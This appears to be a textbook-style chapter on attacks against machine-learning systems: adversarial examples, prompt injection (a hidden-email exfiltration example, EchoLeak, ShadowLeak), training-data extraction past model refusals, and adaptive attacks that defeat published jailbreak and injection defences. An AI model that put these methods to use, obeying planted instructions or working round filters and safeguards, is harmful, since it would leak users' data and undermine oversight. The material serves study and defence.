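In a linear model, the sign of each weight tells the attacker which way to move the matching input. A neural network has many layers of weights, so the attacker computes a *gradient* instead, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each input value changes. Developers compute gradients for the weights in every step of training, and the same method works for the inputs. If the gradient is 3 for one value and −0.5 for another, the attacker raises the first by ε and lowers the second by ε. Goodfellow and colleagues called this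 the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the fast gradient sign method on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to ε = 0.25 on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink. People can still read digits altered by that much. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the altered digits. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Later attacks take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any value that has moved further than ε. They need more computation but usually find more damaging changes.

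Researchers still disagree about why neural networks are easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the networks' largely linear behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that models rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people do not perceive. The linear example shows that small changes can add up, but linearity is probably not the whole explanation for deep networks.

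### Attacking without the weights

An attacker who cannot see the weights can estimate the gradient by querying the model. Suppose the model's confidence in "cat" falls from 0.900 to 0.897 when the attacker raises one input value by 0.01. The slope for that value is about −0.3, so raising it lowers the model's confidence in "cat". Testing 1,000 values one at a time would take 1,000 queries for each step, but more efficient methods use fewer queries by changing many values at once.

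If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start with a picture the model labels a dog and gradually alter it to look more like the cat photograph, keeping only the changes that preserve the label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker can do most of this work in private on a surrogate model. If there is no suitable model to download, the attacker can train one on similar data or on the target's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to prepare an adversarial example and then submits it to the target, which may take only one query. The attack can succeed even if the surrogate differs considerably from the target. In the linear example, suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for 750 of the 1,000 inputs. The attacker's changes to those 750 inputs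 lower the target's score, while the changes to the other 250 raise it. The net effect is a drop of 500 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.5, which still takes the photograph's score from 0.4 to −0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then showed them to a much simpler, linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. They would have agreed about 11% of the time if the simpler classifier had picked randomly among the nine wrong digits. Attackers can also prepare an example against several surrogates at once, so that it depends less on the quirks of any one.

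Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector could not classify with confidence. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of gradient calculations. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some involving masks or deepfakes. Such methods require almost no knowledge of the model, and a defence against tiny changes to pixels might not stop them.

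### Training on adversarial examples

*Adversarial training* is the most widely studied defence. In each round, the developer attacks the current model, adds the resulting examples to the training data with their correct labels, and updates the weights. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights w that minimise

(1/n) · Σ max loss( f(xᵢ + ηᵢ; w), yᵢ )

where the maximum is over all changes ηᵢ that stay within the limit ε. Finding that maximum exactly is usually impractical, so the developer uses the strongest attack that the computing budget allows. If the attack takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

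Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut their network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but tested it only against their own one-step attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathers results for 186 adversarially trained image models, all tested against the same four stronger attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each of three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

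| Images and limit | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Best undefended model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the defended model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as the best undefended one (6.4% against 0.5%). Few companies would accept that unless they expected to be attacked often. Adversarial training explains only part of this gap, because the best undefended models also have better architectures. Where Bunzel could compare models with the same architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the images and the limit. The newest model in the collection dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

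The figures for accuracy under attack also depend on the attacks used, and an adaptive attack could lower them.

### Certified defences

A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given input. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model. Size is usually measured as the overall length of the change, √(η₁² + η₂² + …), rather than the largest change to any single value.

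One approach limits how fast the model's score can change. If the score never changes by more than K times the length of the change in the input, then an input with score f(x) is safe against every change shorter than |f(x)|/K. In the linear example, K is √(1,000 × 0.1²) = 3.16, so the photograph that scored 0.4 is safe against changes shorter than 0.4/3.16 = 0.13. The attacker's change had length √(1,000 × 0.01²) = 0.32, so the guarantee did not cover it.

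For a deep network, developers can get a value for K by multiplying the limits of the separate layers, but the product quickly grows too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a change give K = 1,024, which shrinks the certified length almost to nothing. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building networks from operations that never lengthen a change, which keeps K at 1. Their most accurate CIFAR-10 model classifies 92.7% of ordinary images correctly. For 81.7% of images, it gives the right answer with a proof that no change of length up to 36/255 (about 0.14) can alter that answer. For changes up to three times that length, the figure falls to 55.8%. On ImageNet, their largest model classifies 57.0% of ordinary images correctly, and 41.2% with a certificate for the shorter length.

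The 81.7% is higher than the 75.3% that adversarial training achieved on the same pictures, but the attacker in the certified case is much weaker. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by about two-thirds of one brightness step. The adversarially trained model was tested against changes of up to eight steps in every value.

Another approach, *randomised smoothing*, runs the model on many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. The guarantee is probabilistic because it rests on a sample of copies, and each answer requires many runs of the model. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) rates smoothing and networks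 with a limited K as the best current methods for this kind of limit. Formal verification, which checks a network's calculations with logical tools, can also provide proofs but is hard to scale to large networks.

None of these certificates would have helped ID.me, because a mask changes a picture by far more than they cover. They are also of little use for text, where replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

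### Instructions and data in one stream

An attacker may be able to manipulate a language model by putting instructions in the text it reads, without searching for tiny changes to the input. This is called "prompt injection", a term David C dates to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The problem arises when an application combines its own instructions with someone else's text and relies on the model to tell them apart.

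The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens. It then computes

q(next token | instructions, request, documents)

and every token after the bar can influence the result. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to the instructions. But the model has only learned a tendency to respect those marks, and nothing enforces it. A database can enforce such a boundary. With a *parameterised query*, the program sends the command and the customer's input separately, and the database never runs the input as a command.

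Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email and send messages. The owner has invited colleagues to a picnic, and one guest's reply contains a hidden line of text.

1. The owner asks the assistant to summarise the day's email.
2. The application fetches the emails and joins them to its standing instructions and the owner's request.
3. The guest's reply says that he will bring salad. In white letters on a white background, it also asks any assistant reading it to send him the word "lemonade".
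4. The model reads the request along with everything else. Requests to send messages are usually followed by the command that sends one, so the model may produce that command.
5. The application recognises a valid command from an assistant with permission to send messages, and carries it out.
6. The owner reads a correct summary that mentions the salad but not the message.

The guest had no access to the owner's account, but he used an assistant that did. Security engineers call a program misused this way a *confused deputy*. The prank is harmless, but the same steps would work if the hidden line asked for the contents of another email. That attack requires an assistant that reads text from strangers, has access to private information, and can send that information out.

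### EchoLeak

In 2025 the security company Aim Security demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how it worked. The attacker sent an email containing instructions, which Copilot later read while doing other work. Without the victim having to click on anything, Copilot followed the instructions, retrieved information from elsewhere in the organisation, and put it into an outgoing request that the attacker could observe.

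Microsoft rated the flaw, known as EchoLeak, at 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers. A case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it the first real-world attack of this kind on a deployed product to require no action by the victim. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack also began with an email but required the user to click a link.

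Such attacks can be hard for the victim's security team to detect. In a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions caused ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to send data from a Gmail inbox to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so the user's employer might have found no trace of it in its records.

### How often injection succeeds

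*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models from 2025. The 41 scenarios involved assistants that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the assistant take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make the assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and omit it from a summary of urgent messages.

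Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Employees of several companies whose models were tested helped write the study, but participants saw only randomly assigned names for the models, so they could not easily favour one.

Even a 0.5% success rate is high for an attack that takes as little effort as sending an email. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who sent 200 different emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, 26 emails would give a 90% chance.

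Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover or guess both. But the competition also lowered the success rate by excluding attacks that worked but left a visible sign, and by averaging over beginners and experts. A skilled attacker who also knew the system well might do better than these figures suggest. The figures are also weak evidence about models released since, because the organisers shared the new attacks with developers, who may have trained their models on them.

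### Training, filtering and system design

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, or mark the documents more clearly so that the model is less likely to treat their text as instructions. The seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models in the competition suggests that developers can reduce the risk considerably, though the models differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one training method. No model reached zero, and David C doubts that any ever will.

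A filter checks text before the model reads it. Filters that look for known phrases are weak because an attacker can reword the same request in many ways. A filter can also be a trained model, but it will have its own weaknesses. Suppose a filter misses 5% of malicious emails and the assistant obeys 0.5% of those it reads. If the two failures are independent, one malicious email in 4,000 succeeds. But an attacker who can test emails against the same filter will send only those that pass, and the success rate rises back to 0.5%, or one in 200.

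The designer of the surrounding system can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and limit what happens when it does. In 2023 Martin R suggested placing fixed rules over a model to block damaging actions. David C passes on a simple version of the idea from an online discussion, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the picnic assistant had opened a guest's email, the application would refuse to send any message without the owner's approval, even if the hidden line had persuaded the model to send the word "lemonade".

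This is the best of the three approaches for preventing harmful actions, because it does not depend on recognising the attack. However, it makes the assistant less useful. An owner who wants it to answer 50 routine emails must approve 50 replies, and may soon stop reading them. Designers must also find every way information can leave the system. In EchoLeak it left through an outgoing request, which a rule about sending emails might have missed. Restrictions on actions also do not protect the assistant's answers. In the deadline scenario, a rule could stop the assistant from marking the email as read, but the model could still leave the email out of the summary.

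The approaches work best together because training and filtering make attacks rarer, while design limits the damage. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C advises against using a language model for the task.

### What the attacker needs to know

| Attack | About the model | About the system around it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on the target itself | Architecture and weights | How the system resizes or compresses inputs |
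| Repeated queries | Nothing in advance | Whether it returns scores or only labels, and how many queries it allows |
| Surrogate and transfer | The task; similar training data or architecture helps | How the system resizes or compresses inputs |
| Masks, cropping and blurring | Nothing | That an automated check exists, and roughly what it looks for |
| Prompt injection | That a language model will read the text | Where outside text enters, what the assistant can reach, and how data can leave |

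For the attacks in the first and third rows, the attacker needs to know how the system processes inputs, because resizing or compressing a picture can erase small changes before they reach the model. An attacker who targets a system that uses a camera must also allow for distance, angle and lighting, as researchers did when they put stickers on road signs.

Prompt injection requires more knowledge of the product than of the model. An attacker can learn much about the product from advertisements and user guides, or by opening an account. Knowing which model it uses helps the attacker rehearse but may not be essential, since Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. An attacker who does not know which tools an assistant has must guess, and David C recommends logging failed attempts to use tools because they may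 reveal this guessing.

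## What can a model reveal about its training data?

Prompt injection can make an assistant reveal documents it reads while it runs. A model can also reveal its training data, even if its owner keeps that data on a separate machine or has since deleted it.

### Why models memorise

For most training examples, a model can lower its loss by learning general patterns such as grammar. But no general pattern predicts a particular person's phone number, so the model can lower its loss on the number only by storing it in some form. A model is also more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, such as the opening of a famous novel, because each repetition influences the weights again.

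Large networks have the capacity to memorise a great deal of their training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, shuffled the names on a collection of celebrity photographs and trained a network on them. The network learned 99.6% of the wrong names, but identified people in new photographs no better than chance. Some researchers suspect that the best performance requires memorisation, so developers may not be able to prevent it during training without making their models perform worse.

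### Four attacks on training data

The attacks differ in what the attacker learns. All of them target the data, whereas model extraction copies the model.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether the developer used a particular record | A named patient's note was in a clinic's training data |
| Training-data extraction | The text itself | Pages of a novel |
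| Reconstruction | What a record, or the person in it, looked like | A recognisable face |
| Property inference | A fact about the whole dataset | The share of a bank's customers who default on loans |

Reconstruction can also expose data other than pictures. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which researchers who knew a patient's age, height and weight worked out genetic traits from a medical model's outputs.

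### Testing whether a record was used

Suppose a clinic for a stigmatised disease has trained a language model on its patients' notes. An attacker has a copy of one patient's note and wants to know whether the clinic used it, which would reveal the diagnosis. A model can predict a routine note well without having trained on it, so a low loss on the note is not enough evidence. The attacker therefore trains similar models without the note and compares their losses on it with that of the clinic's model.

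Suppose models trained without the note have an average loss of 3.0 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The clinic's model has a loss of 2.0, which is 2.5 standard deviations below that average. If the losses follow a normal curve, only 0.6% of models trained without the note would have a loss of 2.0 or lower, so a test that flags those losses has a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If models trained with the note have an average loss of 1.8 and the same standard deviation, the test detects 69% of them.

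This is a strong test, but its results can still be misleading. Suppose the attacker applies it to 10,000 notes, and the clinic used 100 of them for training. The test correctly flags 69 of those 100 and wrongly flags about 61 of the other 9,900, so almost half of the notes it flags were not used in training.

The attacker also needs similar data and enough computing power to train the comparison models. Few people could afford to do this for a large language model. An attacker can instead compare the target model with another company's model, but that company may have trained on the same record.

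### Recovering whole books

Extraction is easier to check because it produces the text itself. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025.

1. They gave the model the opening words of a book, usually part of the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue exactly as in the original.
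2. If the answer roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text.
3. They compared the output with the real book and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

The score is the number of words in those passages divided by the number of words in the book. The table gives the best single run for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

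| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of three other books. Most experiments, however, recovered 10% or less of a book. Ahmed and colleagues also mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, was known to have memorised heavily. They used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. All four models date from 2025, and the results are weak evidence about their successors.

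Attackers who hold the weights can extract training data more easily because they can control how the model chooses each token. Earlier work used this control to extract the same book in full from Llama 3.1 70B with a short prompt.

### How long a match has to be

A match between a model's output and a text is evidence of memorisation only if it is too long to be a coincidence. If a model that had never seen a book had an even chance of guessing each next word, it would match five words in a row one time in 32, but 37 words only about one time in 137 billion. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

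Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accuses another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, of ignoring this standard. That paper reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books, but its measure counted matches as short as five words. Its prompts contained detailed summaries of the target passages, and it collected 100 answers to each prompt. A model could have produced many short matches just by rewording the summaries.

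Cooper's best evidence comes from the paper's own figures. GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, and the paper treated such results as "near-zero extraction". If that score indicates almost no extraction, the same score elsewhere cannot show that a model reproduced a fifth of a book. Cooper co-wrote the study of commercial models and favours its stricter counting method, but anyone can check this objection against the published numbers. Cooper also accepts that the paper's longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction.

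The paper lacks a *negative control*, which would apply the same procedure to books published after the model's training ended. Any score on those books would be a false positive. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o text alone cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or roughly $140 a book. The result was scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without the original.

### Reconstructing faces

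An attacker who has the weights of a face-recognition model can use them to reconstruct a target's face. The attacker starts with a program trained on pictures of other people to generate realistic faces, then adjusts the generated face until the model identifies it as the target with high confidence. When Torp and colleagues tested this on an undefended model, a separate recognition system identified the resulting face as the right person 88% of the time.

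Many defences try to reduce how much information a model holds about its training images. Torp and colleagues argue that this reduction is not why the defences work. They deleted about 98% of the pixels in every training photograph, keeping only pixels chosen so that a model could still learn to recognise people. Reconstruction from a model trained on these photographs still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary model of similar accuracy.

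The attack failed on the models that had memorised shuffled names, since each name now belonged to a mixture of people and there was no single face to recover. These models were still not private, because an attacker who knew the shuffled names could run a nearly perfect membership test. The model would give the assigned name for almost every photograph it had trained on and almost no others.

Torp and colleagues build on one explanation of adversarial examples, which is that models rely partly on patterns people do not perceive. These patterns don't help an attacker reconstruct a recognisable face from the training data, but tiny changes to a picture can disrupt them. A defence that makes a model rely more on these patterns therefore protects the training data but makes the model easier to fool.

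One defence that closely fits this account starts from a public model and trains only the later layers on the private photographs. This cut successful reconstructions from 88% to 19%. But when an attacker could change each colour value by about an eighth of one brightness step, the defended model's accuracy fell to zero, while the undefended model's was still 90%. Across 18 models, accuracy under such attacks predicted most of the variation in how often reconstruction succeeded. The pattern did not hold for defences that obstruct the attacker's calculations.

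That correlation comes from a small sample, so their experiment is better evidence. They altered a photograph of one person until the model identified it as another person, then trained the model to treat the second name as correct. This is the reverse of adversarial training. They trained ten models and used this method on a randomly chosen half, which cut the rate of successful reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%.

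A developer who uses adversarial training to make a face-recognition model harder to fool may expose the people in its training data. Torp and colleagues tested only image classifiers whose weights the attacker holds, and they leave open whether the same trade-off exists in language models.

### Inferring a bank's default rate

Property inference can expose a business secret without revealing anything about a particular customer. Yang and colleagues consider a bank that sells a model for predicting which customers will open a long-term deposit. A competitor wants to know what share of the bank's customers have defaulted on loans, a figure the model was never meant to predict.

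1. The competitor collects similar customer data and draws many training sets from it, with different default rates.
2. It trains a *shadow model* on each set and records the model's weights, or its answers to a fixed list of queries if the bank sells only query access.
3. It trains an attack model to estimate the default rate from these records, and applies it to the bank's model.

Yang and colleagues strengthen the attack by giving more weight to shadow models that resemble the target. The weight is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the shadow model's parameters or answers and the target's. With σ² = 0.75, their main setting, a shadow model at d² = 3 counts about one-seventh as much as one identical to the target.

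In their defence, the bank adjusts its model to increase a simulated attacker's error while keeping its own predictions accurate. The attacker then adapts, and the two steps repeat until neither side changes much. They tested this on 100 random splits of a Portuguese bank's customer records, with the attacker trying to infer whether the default rate was above or below 5%. The attacker was right 55% of the time with the model's weights and 52% with queries, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the bank prepared only for an attacker who did not adapt, those figures were 60% and 61%.

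The defended model predicted customers' decisions with about 90% accuracy, but always predicting "no" would do almost as well because about 88% of the customers in this public dataset declined the deposit. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model is useful. The simulated competitor had records from the same bank, which a real competitor would probably lack. Yang and colleagues prove that the contest reaches a stable outcome under certain assumptions, but their proof does not rule out a better attack.

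### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* guarantees a limit on how much any one record can affect what an attacker sees, and the limit holds against every attack, including future ones. During training, the developer limits how far any single record can move the weights and adds random noise. Adding or removing one record can then change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy (practical versions add a tiny allowance to this limit). The membership test on the clinic's notes had a false-positive rate of 0.6% and detected 69% of the notes the clinic had used. With ε = 1, no test with that false-positive rate could detect more than 0.6% × 2.72, or about 1.6%. With ε = 8, the guarantee would allow almost any detection rate. The noise makes the model less accurate, and Yang and colleagues found that noise-based defences, including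 this one, often made the bank's model significantly worse. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so it weakens for text that appears in many records. It does not directly protect a default rate, which hardly depends on any one customer.

### When the training data is secret

To measure a membership test's false-positive rate, researchers need records that the developer did not train on. For most commercial models, only the developer can identify such records with certainty. Researchers have often relied on dates, treating text from before the end of training as used and later text as unused. Critics have shown that some apparently successful tests on language models had only detected differences in date or topic between the two sets.

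Suppose the older articles come from 2023 and the newer ones from 2025. A rule that searches for "2025" could separate many of them without using the model. The model may also predict the newer articles less accurately because they describe unfamiliar events, even if it never trained on the older ones. A fair test would use randomly chosen articles from one source, including some that the developer trained on and some that it held back. Outsiders usually can't arrange this without the developer's help.

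The negative control that Cooper recommends for extraction also uses newer books, but the difference in dates matters much less there. A book's age might make it slightly easier to predict, but it would not lead a model to reproduce 100 words in a row.

Long extracted passages are the best evidence available to outsiders. Ahmed and colleagues did not know what the four companies had trained their models on, but memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation for passages thousands of words long. Such a passage doesn't show whether the developer took it from a purchased copy, a pirated one or a website. A failed attempt to extract a text proves little, because a model may have memorised the text and still refuse to produce it. GPT-4.1, for example, stopped at the end of the first chapter.

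A novelist may thus be able to show that a company used her book, but not that it didn't. The clinic's patient is worse off, because a model is less likely to reproduce a note word for word if it appears only once in the training data. The patient would therefore have to rely on a membership test that outsiders cannot properly check. To judge the risk, the patient would need to know whether the clinic used the note, how many copies were in the data, and whether the clinic trained with differential privacy and at what ε.

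Publishing the clinic's data would answer the first two questions, but it would expose every other patient. Public summaries of training data, which some laws require, are usually too general to show whether the data includes a particular person's record. The developer, or an auditor with access to the data, could look up that person's record for them without publishing the rest.

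## Does keeping the design secret protect the system?

A clinic may keep its training data private to protect its patients. Developers also withhold architectures, defences and test results, often because they believe attackers would benefit from them. Security engineers call relying on this kind of secrecy *security through obscurity*, and most distrust it for reasons that date from the age of the telegraph.

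### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. The modern form, *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

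Under the principle, a system can still have secrets, but they should be small and easy to change. If a spy photographs an army's cipher machine, the army can choose a new key the same day, but if it was relying on the wiring staying secret, it must design and distribute new machines.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning and sets two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. The paper's example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output. An attacker who expects (0.9, 0.1) and receives (1.2, −0.3) can subtract the first from the second and find the secret, (0.3, −0.4), after one query.

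The weights are an imperfect key for an AI system. The owner can keep them on a server, but replacing them means training the model again, and adversarial examples prepared on a stolen copy would often fool the new model too. Model extraction shows that the weights also partly fail the second condition.

Attackers can easily extract secrets embedded in a language-model application, although the secrets are also easy to replace. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings on. All three leaked every embedded secret, the first two within ten rounds of attack.

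Some researchers have tried to build a secret key into an image classifier. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, made the algorithm public and kept only the key secret. They report that when the attacker had black-box or grey-box access, this worked against the best-known attacks of the time. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each picture just before it enters the model, but changing the key means retraining the model. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds keys into the network so that an attack on one copy fails on a copy with a different key. But according to the paper, a separate key for every unit would be impractical for products that sell for a few dollars.

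Ordinary passwords and signing keys meet both conditions. So do random numbers that the system generates anew for each query, which Carlini and colleagues accept as long as the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. These secrets protect access to a model or add uncertainty to its answers, but they don't replace the weights, which remain large, expensive and exposed to every customer's queries.

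### What secrecy buys

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) rejects reliance on secrecy but concedes that the intuition behind it is technically correct. If a developer builds the best protection it can and then hides the design, attacks may be harder because attackers must first work out what they are facing. An attacker can always ignore information, so knowing more never makes the best available attack worse. Knowing an image classifier's weights can make the attack much better, because it lets the attacker compute the exact gradient.

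Less important details can also help an attacker. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) used a model's answers to infer hidden properties, such as its architecture and how its developer had trained it, and found that knowing them made the model easier to fool. The experiment supports both sides of the debate over secrecy, because the details were worth hiding, but hiding them did not stop an outsider from recovering them.

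Secrecy can also expose attackers, because someone who doesn't know how a filter works has to probe it, and the provider may notice. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) develops a broader argument of this kind. Modern definitions of security let attackers query the system freely but don't let the system query the attackers. The paper treats security as a game in which the two sides have unequal information, and explores whether defenders could do better by studying attackers and hiding from them.

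AI systems also have their own reason for secrecy. Many of them optimise a score that stands in for the real aim, and people who know how the score is calculated can improve it without serving that aim. Suppose a spam filter blocks every email that scores above 5. A spammer who can calculate the score will edit an email until it scores 4.9. Publishing the scoring method has made the filter less useful, even though its code has no bug. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in ordinary security. They also point out that outsiders can't properly analyse a system without its metrics.

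### Why design secrets leak

A system's design is hard to keep secret because employees change jobs, contractors see internal documents, and customers can query the product. Researchers have found the hidden width of an OpenAI model through its API for $200 and have recovered scrambled weights from customers' devices. Attackers may not need the hidden detail. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, observes that attackers can easily get around hidden gradients by using a surrogate model. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) also finds that concealment gives limited protection against a motivated attacker.

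Information hidden by randomness can also leak if an attacker can repeat the same query. Suppose a model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. The average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the attacker learns the true score quite accurately. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) reports this weakness in a randomised model.

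Hall and colleagues also object that secrecy keeps out the people who would report flaws. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, so cryptographers invite attacks before they trust a design. NIST's competitions for new encryption standards require a full public description of every candidate so that anyone can try to break it. Openness helps only if competent people examine the design and its owner fixes the flaws they find. In machine learning, most of the published defences that such people have examined have failed.

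### Defences that failed under examination

A *static* test runs a fixed collection of known attacks against a defence, while an *adaptive* test uses attacks designed for that defence. Carlini and colleagues say that resisting attackers who don't know about the defence is a bare minimum and doesn't show how well the defence will work later.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented, without proofs, as protecting image classifiers against white-box attackers. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning they made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the inputs that fool the model.

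For example, suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before the picture reaches the model. Raising a value from 0.52 to 0.53 changes nothing, because both round to 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the usual attack has no direction to follow. Raising it to 0.56 rounds it to 0.6 and may change the model's answer, so harmful inputs still exist even though the usual attack can't find them.

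Athalye and colleagues kept their attacks within the limits specified for each defence. They fully circumvented six of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients and partly circumvented the other. Under attack, four of the models classified no pictures correctly, and two classified 5% and 9% correctly. The last classified 55% correctly, but its pictures were handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than photographs. These figures are for each defence alone, although some had originally been combined with adversarial training. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Their models classified 47% and 15% correctly under attack, the second against smaller changes to the pictures.

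Their list of warning signs is useful to anyone reading a developer's test results. For example, an attacker who has the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't. If the white-box attack, which uses the weights, is weaker, the tester has probably used it badly.

Outsiders could test all nine defences because they were public. A company that had secretly adopted one of the seven weak ones would have had the same weakness but would not have been warned about it.

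### The same test on language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise with twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get past the model's restrictions. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with automated methods and ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attackers' success rates against most of the defences had originally been reported as near zero.

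| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on sample attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard (71%) |
| A secret hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; MELON 76–95% |

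Some of these defenses had looked excellent in static tests, where fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

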